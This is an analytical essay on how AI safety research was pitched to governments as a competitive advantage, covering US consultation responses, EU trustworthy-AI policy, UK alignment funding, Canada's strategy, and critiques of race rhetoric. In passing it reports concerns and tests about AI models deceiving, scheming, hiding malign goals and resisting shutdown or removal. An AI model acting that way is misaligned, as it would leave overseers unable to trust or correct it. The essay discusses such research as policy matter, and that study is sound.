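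| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A stronger AI Safety Institute; help from intelligence agencies in protecting laboratories; export controls | Terrorists and hostile states could misuse AI; businesses need reliable AI | Neither by name, but asks for a US lead in reliability |

OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily let officials test their models and learn about the risks in return for protection from state laws on the security of advanced models. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. Under the proposal, the government would also check foreign models for backdoors. OpenAI used the word "aligned" about countries rather than AI models, saying it wanted "as much of the world as possible" to be aligned to democratic values. The Frontier Model Forum similarly hoped for "global alignment" on security practices.

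Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* judged OpenAI's response even weaker on safety than Google's, and complained that its five-page introduction never mentions AI risks. The introduction does warn against building on DeepSeek's models, though it mentions no danger from OpenAI's own. Transformer found Google's closing pages more substantial. Google wanted NIST to create voluntary tests for major AI risks and to research safety measures such as tamper-proofing. It also proposed that each government test the models of its own companies, and that other countries accept the results.

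Americans for Responsible Innovation came closest to the competitiveness argument, though most of its 26 recommendations concern other matters, such as weapons, cloud computing, scams and job training. It argued that businesses will fully adopt AI only when it reliably avoids major errors, that this needs scientific breakthroughs, and that the breakthroughs might not come from the United States. This is the adoption argument from the previous section, except that the money would go to a government institute instead of universities or startups. Its evidence of Chinese competition is thin. It cites a list of experts on the website of China's equivalent of the AI Safety Institute, which may show that talented people are involved but not how much research they do.

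IAPS asked for the most research. Its five priority areas included the behaviour of AI agents and how language models learn and reason. For the second, it cited work by Olsson and colleagues, who had traced some of a model's ability to learn from its prompt to particular internal components. This is interpretability research, though IAPS didn't call it that. IAPS also proposed centres at the Department of Energy's national laboratories to study explainability, secure design and resistance to attack. All of this appears under the goal "Build trust in American AI", next to proposals on tracking software vulnerabilities and protecting supply chains.

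### Why ask for security

The companies and think tanks made this choice mainly because officials can act on a security threat without accepting contested claims about future AI. An official who funds better protection of model weights has to believe that the weights are valuable and that foreign spies steal valuable things, which hardly anyone in Washington disputes. Funding alignment research because of its long-term importance requires believing that future systems may pursue goals their developers never intended, and perhaps hide them. Experts disagree about how likely that is and how soon it could happen.

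The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, reasoned similarly in its own response. It thought advanced AI would bring new kinds of risk to public safety, but because experts disagree so widely about them, it recommended policies that would hold up in many different scenarios. IAPS wanted the government to build its testing capacity before it was needed, to give it "optionality", the freedom to respond later as the evidence required.

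Advocates can also include contested risks in their requests for testing. IAPS put "deception, scheming, and situational awareness" on its list of abilities that NIST should learn to evaluate. A scheming model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, and situational awareness includes a model's knowledge that it is being tested. An official who doubts that models will ever scheme can still agree to measure whether they do, since a negative result would also be useful.

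After criticism of OpenAI's response, an employee who posts as Roon defended it by saying the company was "crafting their communication to the audience", according to Transformer. This is only one employee's opinion, but it is consistent with the response, which quotes Trump at the top and Vance in its first paragraph.

A simpler explanation for the companies is that they can hire their own alignment researchers, but they can't issue security clearances, change export law or learn what the government knows about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum said that on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the government has expertise and intelligence that exist nowhere else. A company that can ask for only a few things will probably ask for those it can't buy. This explains Anthropic's silence on research funding at least as well as the political argument does. It doesn't explain what the think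 tanks asked for, since they had no laboratories of their own.

One weakness of the security argument is that it relies partly on contested claims. Anthropic's urgency depended on its forecast of powerful AI by 2027, and an official who thought that date absurd would have had less reason to hurry. Security requests could also lose to commercial interests. In July, Anthropic objected that the administration had reversed its policy on the H20 and would let Nvidia sell the chip to China. Anthropic, IAPS and others had asked for the opposite.

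A more basic problem is that testing and security don't fix a model's faults. Anthropic's tests of R1 showed that it would answer dangerous questions, but making it refuse takes research on alignment, interpretability or robustness. Securing a model's weights protects them from theft but doesn't change how the model behaves. If the government had granted all of Anthropic's requests, officials would have known much more about dangerous models but had no better way to fix them.

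### A second consultation, this time about research

Six weeks after the first consultation closed, the administration held another that suited requests for safety research much better. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) invited ideas for a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which would set federal research priorities for the next three to five years. The aim was still to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, but officials now asked about research that "industry is unlikely to address" because it might not make money soon. They noted that neural networks and reinforcement learning both came from government-funded research before they had commercial value.

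The notice lists about a dozen possible areas, including "AI standards, security and reliability" and systems that stay robust in changing conditions. Like the first notice, it mentions neither alignment nor interpretability. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information on the Development of* the plan contains 333 responses, about a thirtieth as many as the first consultation received. Officials promised to consider the earlier responses too.

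The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specialises in defence, recommended "high-risk, high-reward" research projects on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025). It argued that the lack of interpretability makes AI risky to use in operations and slows its adoption across the public sector. This is again an argument about adoption, but the customer is the government itself, so officials could ask their own agencies what they need instead of guessing what foreign buyers want.

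CNAS also explained better than IFP had why companies would not fund all of this research themselves. American firms invested about $109 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese total. CNAS thought some work would still be underfunded because companies have no commercial incentive to prioritize it or publish it. Publication matters because if a company finds a way to detect deception in its own model and keeps the method secret, its customers may benefit, but a hospital using a competitor's model doesn't. Public funding can pay for publishing such methods as well as discovering them.

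IAPS also became more direct. In March it had mentioned deception only as something to test for, but its *Response to OSTP RFI on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence R&D plan* warned that as AI systems become more autonomous they "may become deceptive or even misaligned". The response also drew on an IAPS survey that asked experts to assess 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, which gave IAPS a detailed list of work for the government to fund.

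The different question may explain much of this change. Officials first asked for priority policy actions of any kind, and IAPS proposed security standards and chip controls along with research. When they later asked what research companies would neglect, IAPS discussed misalignment. This suggests that its emphasis in March partly reflected the question, and not just a judgement that alignment wouldn't appeal to officials. Security was still prominent in the second response, where two of the four goals IAPS proposed were to protect AI supply chains and infrastructure and to monitor what adversaries' AI could do.

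## The same argument in Europe, Britain and Canada

Americans who made the competitiveness argument could assume their country had leading AI models to sell. Officials in the European Union, Britain and Canada were in a weaker position because American companies make most of the advanced AI that people there use. These officials still argued that safe or trustworthy AI would bring a national advantage, but they had to find something other than the models to sell.

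### Trustworthy AI as a European brand

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first AI strategy in April 2018. It estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was at most €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with at least €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. Europe was unlikely to compete successfully by spending more than its rivals, and by December the Commission was arguing that leadership on ethics could give European companies a competitive advantage.

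In April 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. One of their seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, is close to the research that American advocates wanted to fund. Others, such as privacy and fairness, have much less to do with it. One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly dismissed trustworthy AI as a marketing story invented by industry. He complained that the group had weakened its list of uses that Europe should never allow.

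In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission said that lack of trust was a main reason people and companies weren't using AI more widely, and that clear rules would fix this. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses and a voluntary quality label for everything else. The label would have been a decent test of the theory, because companies would have kept paying for it only if customers cared. But the Commission left the label out of the AI Act, which it proposed in 2021, and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct instead.

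Under the Act, a company that sells software for screening job applicants must assess the software's risks, keep records, test its accuracy and let a human overrule it. The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting such requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. Together these add 5% to 9% to the cost. The company gains only if customers pay more for a compliant product or buy more of it, which was much harder to estimate.

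There is still no good evidence that trust won European companies any market share. Stanford HAI's AI Index counted three notable AI models from Europe in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Europe therefore had few advanced models of its own to market as trustworthy. The gap mostly reflects money and computing power, so it doesn't show that trust is worthless to customers.

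The high-risk rules can't settle the question either, because the EU postponed them before they took effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. It moved the deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

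The Commission may still have believed that trust was a selling point when it postponed the rules. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, which was a reason to wait regardless of the rules' commercial value. But the Commission presented the amendment as a way to reduce the burden on business, which suggests it didn't expect the rules to win customers for European companies soon.

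### Britain's forecast for an assurance industry

British governments put more emphasis on selling AI assurance, which means testing whether an AI system does what its seller claims and giving the results to people who need to rely on it. For instance, an assurance firm might test a hospital's scan-reading software on patients of different ages and ethnic groups before the hospital buys it. In 2021 a government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, proposed building a world-leading AI assurance industry, modelled partly on cybersecurity.

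In November 2024 the British government reported that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, including 84 specialists. The 524 firms together employed about 12,600 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. The government forecast that the industry's annual contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the obstacles to growth, and put that figure in the headline of its press release.

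The assurance industry would have to grow about 18% a year to get from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion in 11 years, which is possible for a young industry. But the forecast covers only the value of the checking, and the competitiveness argument also depends on AI selling better once it has passed the checks. An assurance industry can grow simply because a law requires audits, just as garages earn money from compulsory car inspections without anyone buying more cars.

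Britain had no general law requiring companies to have their AI audited, so assurance firms depended on customers who chose to have an audit or needed one to comply with foreign rules. Some of those customers were probably preparing for the EU's AI Act, so the delay in Brussels probably hurt British auditors too. The government tried to help in September 2025 with a plan for the profession and an £11 million innovation fund.

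One advantage of assurance over research as a national product is that the provider gets paid for each job. A Canadian bank can read a British paper on testing AI for free, but it has to pay a British firm to run the tests.

### The Alignment Project and the case for trust

Auditors can only test for faults that somebody knows how to detect. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute began funding research on some of the hardest ones through its Alignment Project, which started with over £15 million. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's original call for applications, offered grants of typically £50,000 to £1 million. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that applicants could also get up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and that private funders would offer venture capital.

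In February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. It also announced its first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. It said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and that it wanted to support independent ideas from outside the leading laboratories. Microsoft joined at the same time. Earlier partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI Safety Institute.

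The cost of the first round is unclear. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as available, with a second round to open that summer. On the project's website, the AI Security Institute says the same sum was awarded in the first round. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the second round needed new money.

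The institute's chief scientist and government ministers gave different reasons for the fund. At the launch, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned and highly capable systems could act in ways humans couldn't control. In February, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and argued that alignment research "tackles this head-on". David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, also presented safety as the foundation for realising AI's benefits. The UK government included a warning like Irving's in the announcement, but put it after productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs.

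Narayan's argument holds only if people distrust AI for reasons that alignment research can fix. Some do, and an AI agent that deletes a company's files will put other companies off using AI. But when Canadian officials asked the public about trust in AI a few months earlier, the concerns they recorded were bias, privacy breaches, job losses and the environmental effects of data centres. Alignment research might reduce bias, but it would not address the fear of job losses, because a perfectly obedient AI system could still take someone's job.

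The fund is also an unusual way to pursue a national lead, since it pays foreign researchers and takes money from foreign companies. The government claimed that the fund would cement Britain's position as a world leader in research on advanced AI. Britain gains influence over the field by choosing the projects, but if the research makes AI more reliable, most of the extra sales will go to American companies, including several that helped pay for the research. Britain's main economic gain would come from using better AI in its hospitals and businesses. This is still an argument about adoption, but Britain is making it as a customer, and a customer loses nothing when other countries get the same improvement.

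### Safety as a Canadian specialty

Canada's innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held a 30-day public consultation on a new national AI strategy in October 2025. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 people and organisations answered at least some of the 26 questions, making it the largest consultation in the ministry's history. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa objected that short deadlines favour those with time and resources.

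Safety was easier to raise in the Canadian consultation than in the American one because officials asked directly how to build public trust and safety. They identified a need for "ethical, safety-focused research tied to democratic values" as one of the main themes in the answers. They used several AI models to sort the answers, and people checked the results, but they published no count for this theme. So, as in the United States, nobody can say how many respondents wanted the research, let alone how many thought it would make Canada more competitive.

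The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* named AI safety as a particularly promising field for Canada to lead. The association wanted to use the expertise and credibility of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work in Toronto helped create modern AI and who now warns about its dangers. It argued that Canada could follow the model of Taiwan, which gained allies and security by dominating the manufacture of advanced chips, a crucial part of the technology industry. Canada would do this by choosing one narrow and important area of AI.

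Taiwan's position is strong because its chip factories are very hard to copy. A safety technique is much easier to copy once its inventors have published it, and it does the most good if everyone copies it. The Canadian Bar Association spent most of its submission on ways to protect inventions, including a federal law on trade secrets and a C$250 million fund to help AI companies pay for patents. These measures might keep more of the profit in Canada, but they would also mean fewer safe AI systems elsewhere if they were applied to safety research. The submission didn't discuss this problem.

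The government also asked 28 experts for advice. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* summarises their 32 reports. Gail Murphy of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada wanted the country to become a global leader in responsible AI. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, warned that without public trust there would be a backlash and many investments would be lost.

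Sam Ramadori represented LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that tries to build AI that is safe by design. The recommendations BetaKit picked out from his report are for a coalition of middle powers that would share money, computing power and research, a fund for AI companies whose products have both civilian and military uses, and a few large bets on Canadian businesses, rather than for safety grants.

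Not everyone liked the focus on competition. The *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* from the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, urged the government to move beyond "short-term market competitiveness" and aim for national resilience. Like supporters of the competitive argument, it called for more trusted institutions, but it disagreed with them about the purpose of that trust.

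### What Canada adopted

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy in June 2026, promising to build trust so that all Canadians could use AI "safely and with confidence" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust the "north star". The reasoning is that Canadians benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. The government wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

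The evidence in the strategy supports only part of this. Canada came 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in an international survey, and officials concluded that low trust and poor knowledge of AI were holding the country back. But they also cite Statistics Canada's finding that 78% of businesses not using AI couldn't see how it would benefit what they sell. The officials call this a "translation problem" rather than resistance. A business that sees no use for AI won't buy it just because it has become more trustworthy.

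Three measures come close to what the advocates of a safety specialty wanted:

- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track risks, do technical research and evaluate models.
- A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, which would help buyers identify trustworthy products. This resembles the label that the European Commission dropped.
- Support for research on Canadian models "built with safety at their core". The strategy treats this kind of research, along with the country's ability to build its own models, as a strategic asset.

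The first is about 2% of the $2.3 billion total reported in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* (Stan, 2026), the same amount as a programme to help artists and other creators use AI. The strategy gives no budget for the third. Stan also found no concrete timelines for safety regulation, and Ha (2026) makes a similar complaint in the headline *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. Trust was the main justification for the strategy, but most of the money went to computing power, investment in companies and wider use of AI.

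The strategy presents Cohere and LawZero as a uniquely Canadian combination, though they offer different kinds of trust. Cohere's main selling point is that banks and governments can use its models without exposing sensitive data. LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing AI to oversee the agents that other companies build. ISED thinks such work could become a world-leading solution if it is "scaled commercially". But ISED also says LawZero's non-profit status is meant to protect it from market pressure, so someone would have to turn its research into a product without bringing that pressure back.

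### Who the rival is

In the American responses, the rival was nearly always China. The European strategy of 2018 compared Europe with both the United States and China, and the investment gap with the United States was larger. British ministers named no rival when they announced the new money for alignment. They claimed world leadership, but their argument about adoption didn't depend on competition with other countries.

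Canada's case is the most delicate. The Canadian Bar Association identified the United States and China as the main competitors, and Ramadori wanted an alternative to their "duopoly". The government complained only of "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud computing companies), but it fairly clearly had the United States in mind. In its strategy, it laments that Canadian companies move "south" and warns against relying on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. Canada's main partner in building an alternative is Germany, and the two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026.

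When the rival is American, national control is a large part of what "trusted" means. This gives Canada an advantage that safety research alone can't provide. A company in California can adopt every alignment technique that LawZero publishes, but it is still subject to American law. A Canadian ministry that wants independence from that law might buy from Cohere even if the American model were better aligned.

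A different proposal would have kept Canada out of the race. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, written for the non-profit AI Governance & Safety Canada, Tessari L’Allié (2025) argued that the country's best contribution would be to lead efforts towards a global agreement on AI that could outperform humans. Canada is a more believable neutral broker because it is unlikely to build such a system first. That role would be harder to play if Canada were also promoting its own models as the trusted alternative to everyone else's.

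## The case against the competitiveness argument

Critics of the competitiveness argument often disagree with each other. Some think talk of a race with China will help start one, or that it lowers safety standards for military AI. Others want America to win the race and think safety work will slow the country down. Some safety advocates also doubt that the argument is honest.

### Talking a race into existence

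Two Cambridge researchers warned about race talk seven years before the consultation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. More and more people describe AI development as a race for strategic advantage, and not only in military settings.
2. There is some truth in this, since companies compete for a limited number of talented researchers and countries such as China have announced that they want to lead the world in AI.
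3. Both the talk and a real race carry risks. They can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and they can make conflict more likely.
4. Researchers can help by describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration and responsible progress.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, so the objection was not obscure. Bau and colleagues did the opposite of what the paper recommends by putting "AI Dominance" in the title of their comment.

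Talk alone can do damage because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still built more than a thousand, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

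In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument at greater length. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and on this account the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at almost any intellectual task, is mainly between American companies. Many of the people who describe it as a race with China benefit from doing so, through investments or looser regulation.

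Some of the evidence comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting industries to use AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

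This counts against the idea that there is a race to superintelligence, but not against ordinary competition. China has said since 2017 that it wants to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and its companies compete with American ones for customers. IFP's argument that reliable models will win foreign buyers depends only on this commercial rivalry. Amodei's plan to use a lead of a year or two to make powerful AI safer depends much more on China seriously competing to build it.

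China's current intentions may also change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. British experts made a similar point in a collection of essays from Cambridge University, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. They thought the story's accuracy mattered less than its power to become self-fulfilling. There is a little evidence that this is happening. The White House's action plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that when the plan was published, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

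*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) finds a contradiction in the most ambitious argument for racing. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a country that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. The paper concludes that a race would also raise the risk that people lose control of the systems and that liberal democracy suffers. An advocate who claims only that banks will buy more interpretable models doesn't have this problem, because better banking software wouldn't give a rival country a reason to attack.

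The best reply to these objections is that safety researchers didn't invent the race and couldn't have stopped people talking about it. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. According to Transformer, Sam Altman was asking for billions in public money as early as 2017, telling US intelligence officials that OpenAI had to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided this was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites similar language from both parties, including from Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, who at a May 2025 hearing both spoke of beating China. By then the consultation had asked for ways to sustain American dominance. A researcher who refused to use that word would probably have lost some influence without changing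 the policy.

This is a good defence of people like Bau and colleagues, who arrived late, but it is less convincing for the wider safety movement. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded two research organisations that seem to have helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of staying ahead of China. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Safety researchers also have credibility that companies selling AI to the Pentagon lack. If the people who worry most about AI say that America must dominate it, officials who want to move quickly face fewer critics.

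### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Some of the money for safety research comes from defence. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) think that arms-race language is already weakening the safety of military AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power should be. Starr wanted engineers to estimate the risks and society to decide how much to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

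Engineers can turn a limit like this into a testable requirement. On one widely used scale, an emergency shut-off at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when someone needs it. The limit at the highest level is one in 10,000.

Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead, and that they justify greater risks by pointing to China and to speculative threats to human existence. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", or borrowing terms from safety engineering and loosening their definitions. For example, a safety case is traditionally a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. AI companies have used the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without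 defining a catastrophe or saying how likely one would have to be for the model to count as unsafe.

The particular use matters because a model can do well on general tests and badly at a specific job. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, not for vehicles in general. Likewise, a language model's score on a set of puzzles is very weak evidence of whether the model can pick out targets for an army.

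They also criticise alignment research, which in their view deals with a system's intentions, whereas safety engineering deals with harm from any cause. An air defence system that does exactly what its operators want could still shoot down an airliner because of a faulty radar reading. They partly blame Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" on the redefinition of "safety" to mean speculation about future AI. He could then dismiss safety while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

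Khlaaf and Myers West worry more about the companies than about the military setting low standards if it pays for the research. They want the armed forces to apply existing military safety standards to AI, and they think many AI systems would fail. But they also cite Starr's observation that military organisations and autocracies give too much weight to preserving the state and too little to harm to individuals. They see American AI policy moving in that direction.

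Khlaaf and Myers West's respect for military standards helps the competitiveness argument. Defence users have strong reasons to want reliable AI, since a system that fails in battle can kill the people using it. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and recommended against using them in operations. A military customer might pay for better research on robustness and interpretability than a company rushing to release its next chatbot would.

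Government customers may not stay careful. The Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI models, then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Making a weapon reliable for its operators also doesn't necessarily make it safe for people near its target. A targeting system that always follows its operators' rules can still kill civilians if the rules are too permissive.

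The objection is stronger against companies that sell models to the armed forces than against universities that take defence grants, because taking a grant doesn't put a model into military use. Bau and colleagues also wanted NIST, a civilian agency, to develop the standards. The subtler danger with university research is that officials might treat a programme on AI control as proof that they are managing the problem, and deploy the systems before the research has produced any results.

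### Safety as a brake on American AI

The Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposes most AI regulation, agreed with Bau and colleagues that America has to lead in AI, but thought it would lead only if companies could develop the technology without asking permission. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) supports this with historical examples. Japan largely shut out Western technology for more than two centuries and was then powerless when American warships arrived in 1853. American telecommunications, airlines and energy grew after the government loosened its control of them in the 1970s and 1980s. The Alliance also argues that fear-driven rules nearly stopped the construction of American nuclear plants.

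Nuclear power is the best of these examples. If the Alliance is right about the rules, they caused deaths themselves, because the country burned more coal instead and pollution from coal kills people. Excessive caution about AI could similarly delay new medicines. The airlines are a much worse example. Congress deregulated their fares and routes in 1978, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety, and the industry still grew.

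The Alliance wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI instead of restricting the technology, much as the law bans drunk driving rather than cars. But the law also requires cars to have working brakes, and a ban on misuse would not address unintended harm caused by an AI system.

The group also attacked the research itself, dismissing papers by safety researchers as largely "rigged experiments" without naming any. The criticism is partly fair, because researchers often create artificial situations in which a model is likely to misbehave, as Palisade Research did in its shutdown tests, and a model that misbehaves in a test may rarely do so in ordinary use. But creating these situations on purpose doesn't make the experiments rigged, just as driving cars into walls on purpose doesn't make crash tests rigged. The Alliance also complained that people have so little experience of AI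 that they can only speculate about its risks. That is a good reason to avoid hasty rules, but not to avoid research.

Most of the Alliance's objections concern rules, whereas Bau and colleagues mainly asked for money and voluntary standards. The Alliance wanted DARPA to support research on open AI models, so it didn't object to publicly funded research in principle. The White House sided with both in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" but also made interpretability, control and robustness a priority. The real disagreement about research is whether its benefits outweigh the loss in speed and performance, and the answer probably varies by technique.

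The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing on interest.co.nz, gives a better answer for advocates who also want rules. He argues that regulators will make mistakes but can correct them, while the consequences of rushing out AI without adequate safeguards might be permanent. This is persuasive if the worst outcomes are at all likely, but the nuclear example suggests that correcting a bad rule can take decades.

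### Responses that argued from danger

Unlike some others in the consultation who feared AI, Davis (2025) did not try to sound like the administration. Davis, a computer programmer writing as a private citizen, based the argument only on the danger. Davis thought many worries about misinformation and the misuse of existing AI were overblown, but saw a serious risk that humans would lose control of machines that could do everything people can. Davis asked for a well-funded AI Safety Institute and mandatory reporting of the largest training runs.

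METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, warned in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) that AI systems will plausibly acquire unintended or malign goals, hide them, and resist attempts to remove them. It was also concerned that AI systems were getting better at AI research, which could produce a destabilising feedback loop. METR wanted better security at American AI companies and formal standards for measuring dangerous abilities. It mentioned national security, but did not promise in its summary that these measures would help America win.

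The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, combined the two approaches. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes AI as an existential risk to humanity, but also discusses keeping America's technological lead, coordinating with China and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI told officials that its recommendations would improve American policy whatever the officials believed about extinction.

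ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban superintelligence, used much stronger language of both kinds. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) compared AGI to the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, warned that if companies rush ahead, "we will all be dead", and proposed a regulator that would license the training of large models. It also promised a path that "keeps America in control". Appealing to Trump's reputation as a dealmaker, it suggested that he negotiate "the biggest deal in human history", under which other countries would accept American safety standards and pay their fair share of the costs.

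The Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known open letter on AI in 2023, went furthest in adapting its argument to the audience. The first section of its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) is about protecting the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI. That section makes two demands that had little chance with the Trump administration: a moratorium on AI that might escape human control, and compulsory off-switches for all advanced systems. The institute wrote of "existential challenges to the presidency", whereas MIRI wrote of existential risks to humanity. It also proposed a council of religious leaders to advise on AI, and called responsible development "a strategic advantage" in the race for supremacy. The author, Jason Van Beek, presumably knew his readers, having spent 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate.

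Two other safety groups put American leadership first. Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) begins by strongly agreeing with the White House that the United States can secure its position as the leader in AI, then warns that existing AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of experts, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, organised its response around nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. The fund's summary, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, doesn't mention extinction. It calls for more American chip factories, secure supplies of drones, and cyber weapons that could deter rivals from dangerous AI projects, and it suggests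 that the AI Safety Institute might concentrate on enforcing export controls.

PauseAI campaigns for a worldwide pause in training the most powerful models. It has no known response to the consultation, but in its standing proposal it describes competition as the main obstacle to a pause. PauseAI argues that no country will give up its advantage by pausing for long while others continue, so it wants a treaty that binds everyone.

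These few responses can't represent all 10,068, but they show that fear of AI didn't determine the choice of language. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which wanted some kinds of AI banned, used far more patriotic language than METR and Davis, whose requests were milder. A group asking for something unwelcome has more reason to flatter. The flattery didn't help much here, since the action plan contained no moratorium.

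### Hiding the real reason

An advocate who fears human extinction but talks to officials only about market share is hiding a motive. In *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025), Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, applied a similar standard to AI companies. He complained that they talked about safety in public while their lobbyists described regulation as surrender to China, and he wanted the AI community to demand consistency. His own institute had written about a "global race for AI supremacy" a month earlier, but it had also told the White House that it feared losing control of AI and wanted a moratorium, so its aims were clear.

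Defenders of the argument reply that giving a true secondary reason is common and isn't deceptive. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may mention the cost of cigarettes because the patient cares more about money than about cancer. The doctor believes both reasons, and either one leads to the same decision. Officials also expect advocates to choose arguments that suit the audience, and they can ask about their other reasons.

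The reply fails when knowing the hidden reason would change the decision. An engineer who thinks a bridge is about to collapse might tell the town council only that repairs would shorten journeys. Given what it was told, the council could sensibly resurface the road and leave the cracks in the bridge. A government that funds alignment only to sell more AI could likewise pay for work that pleases customers and neglect the work that the advocate thought might prevent a catastrophe.

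MIRI avoided this by stating its fear openly and then explaining why officials who didn't share it should still accept its recommendations. Rosenblatt was also open about having both reasons. The objection doesn't apply to researchers who sincerely care most about American leadership, but outsiders usually can't tell which researchers those are.

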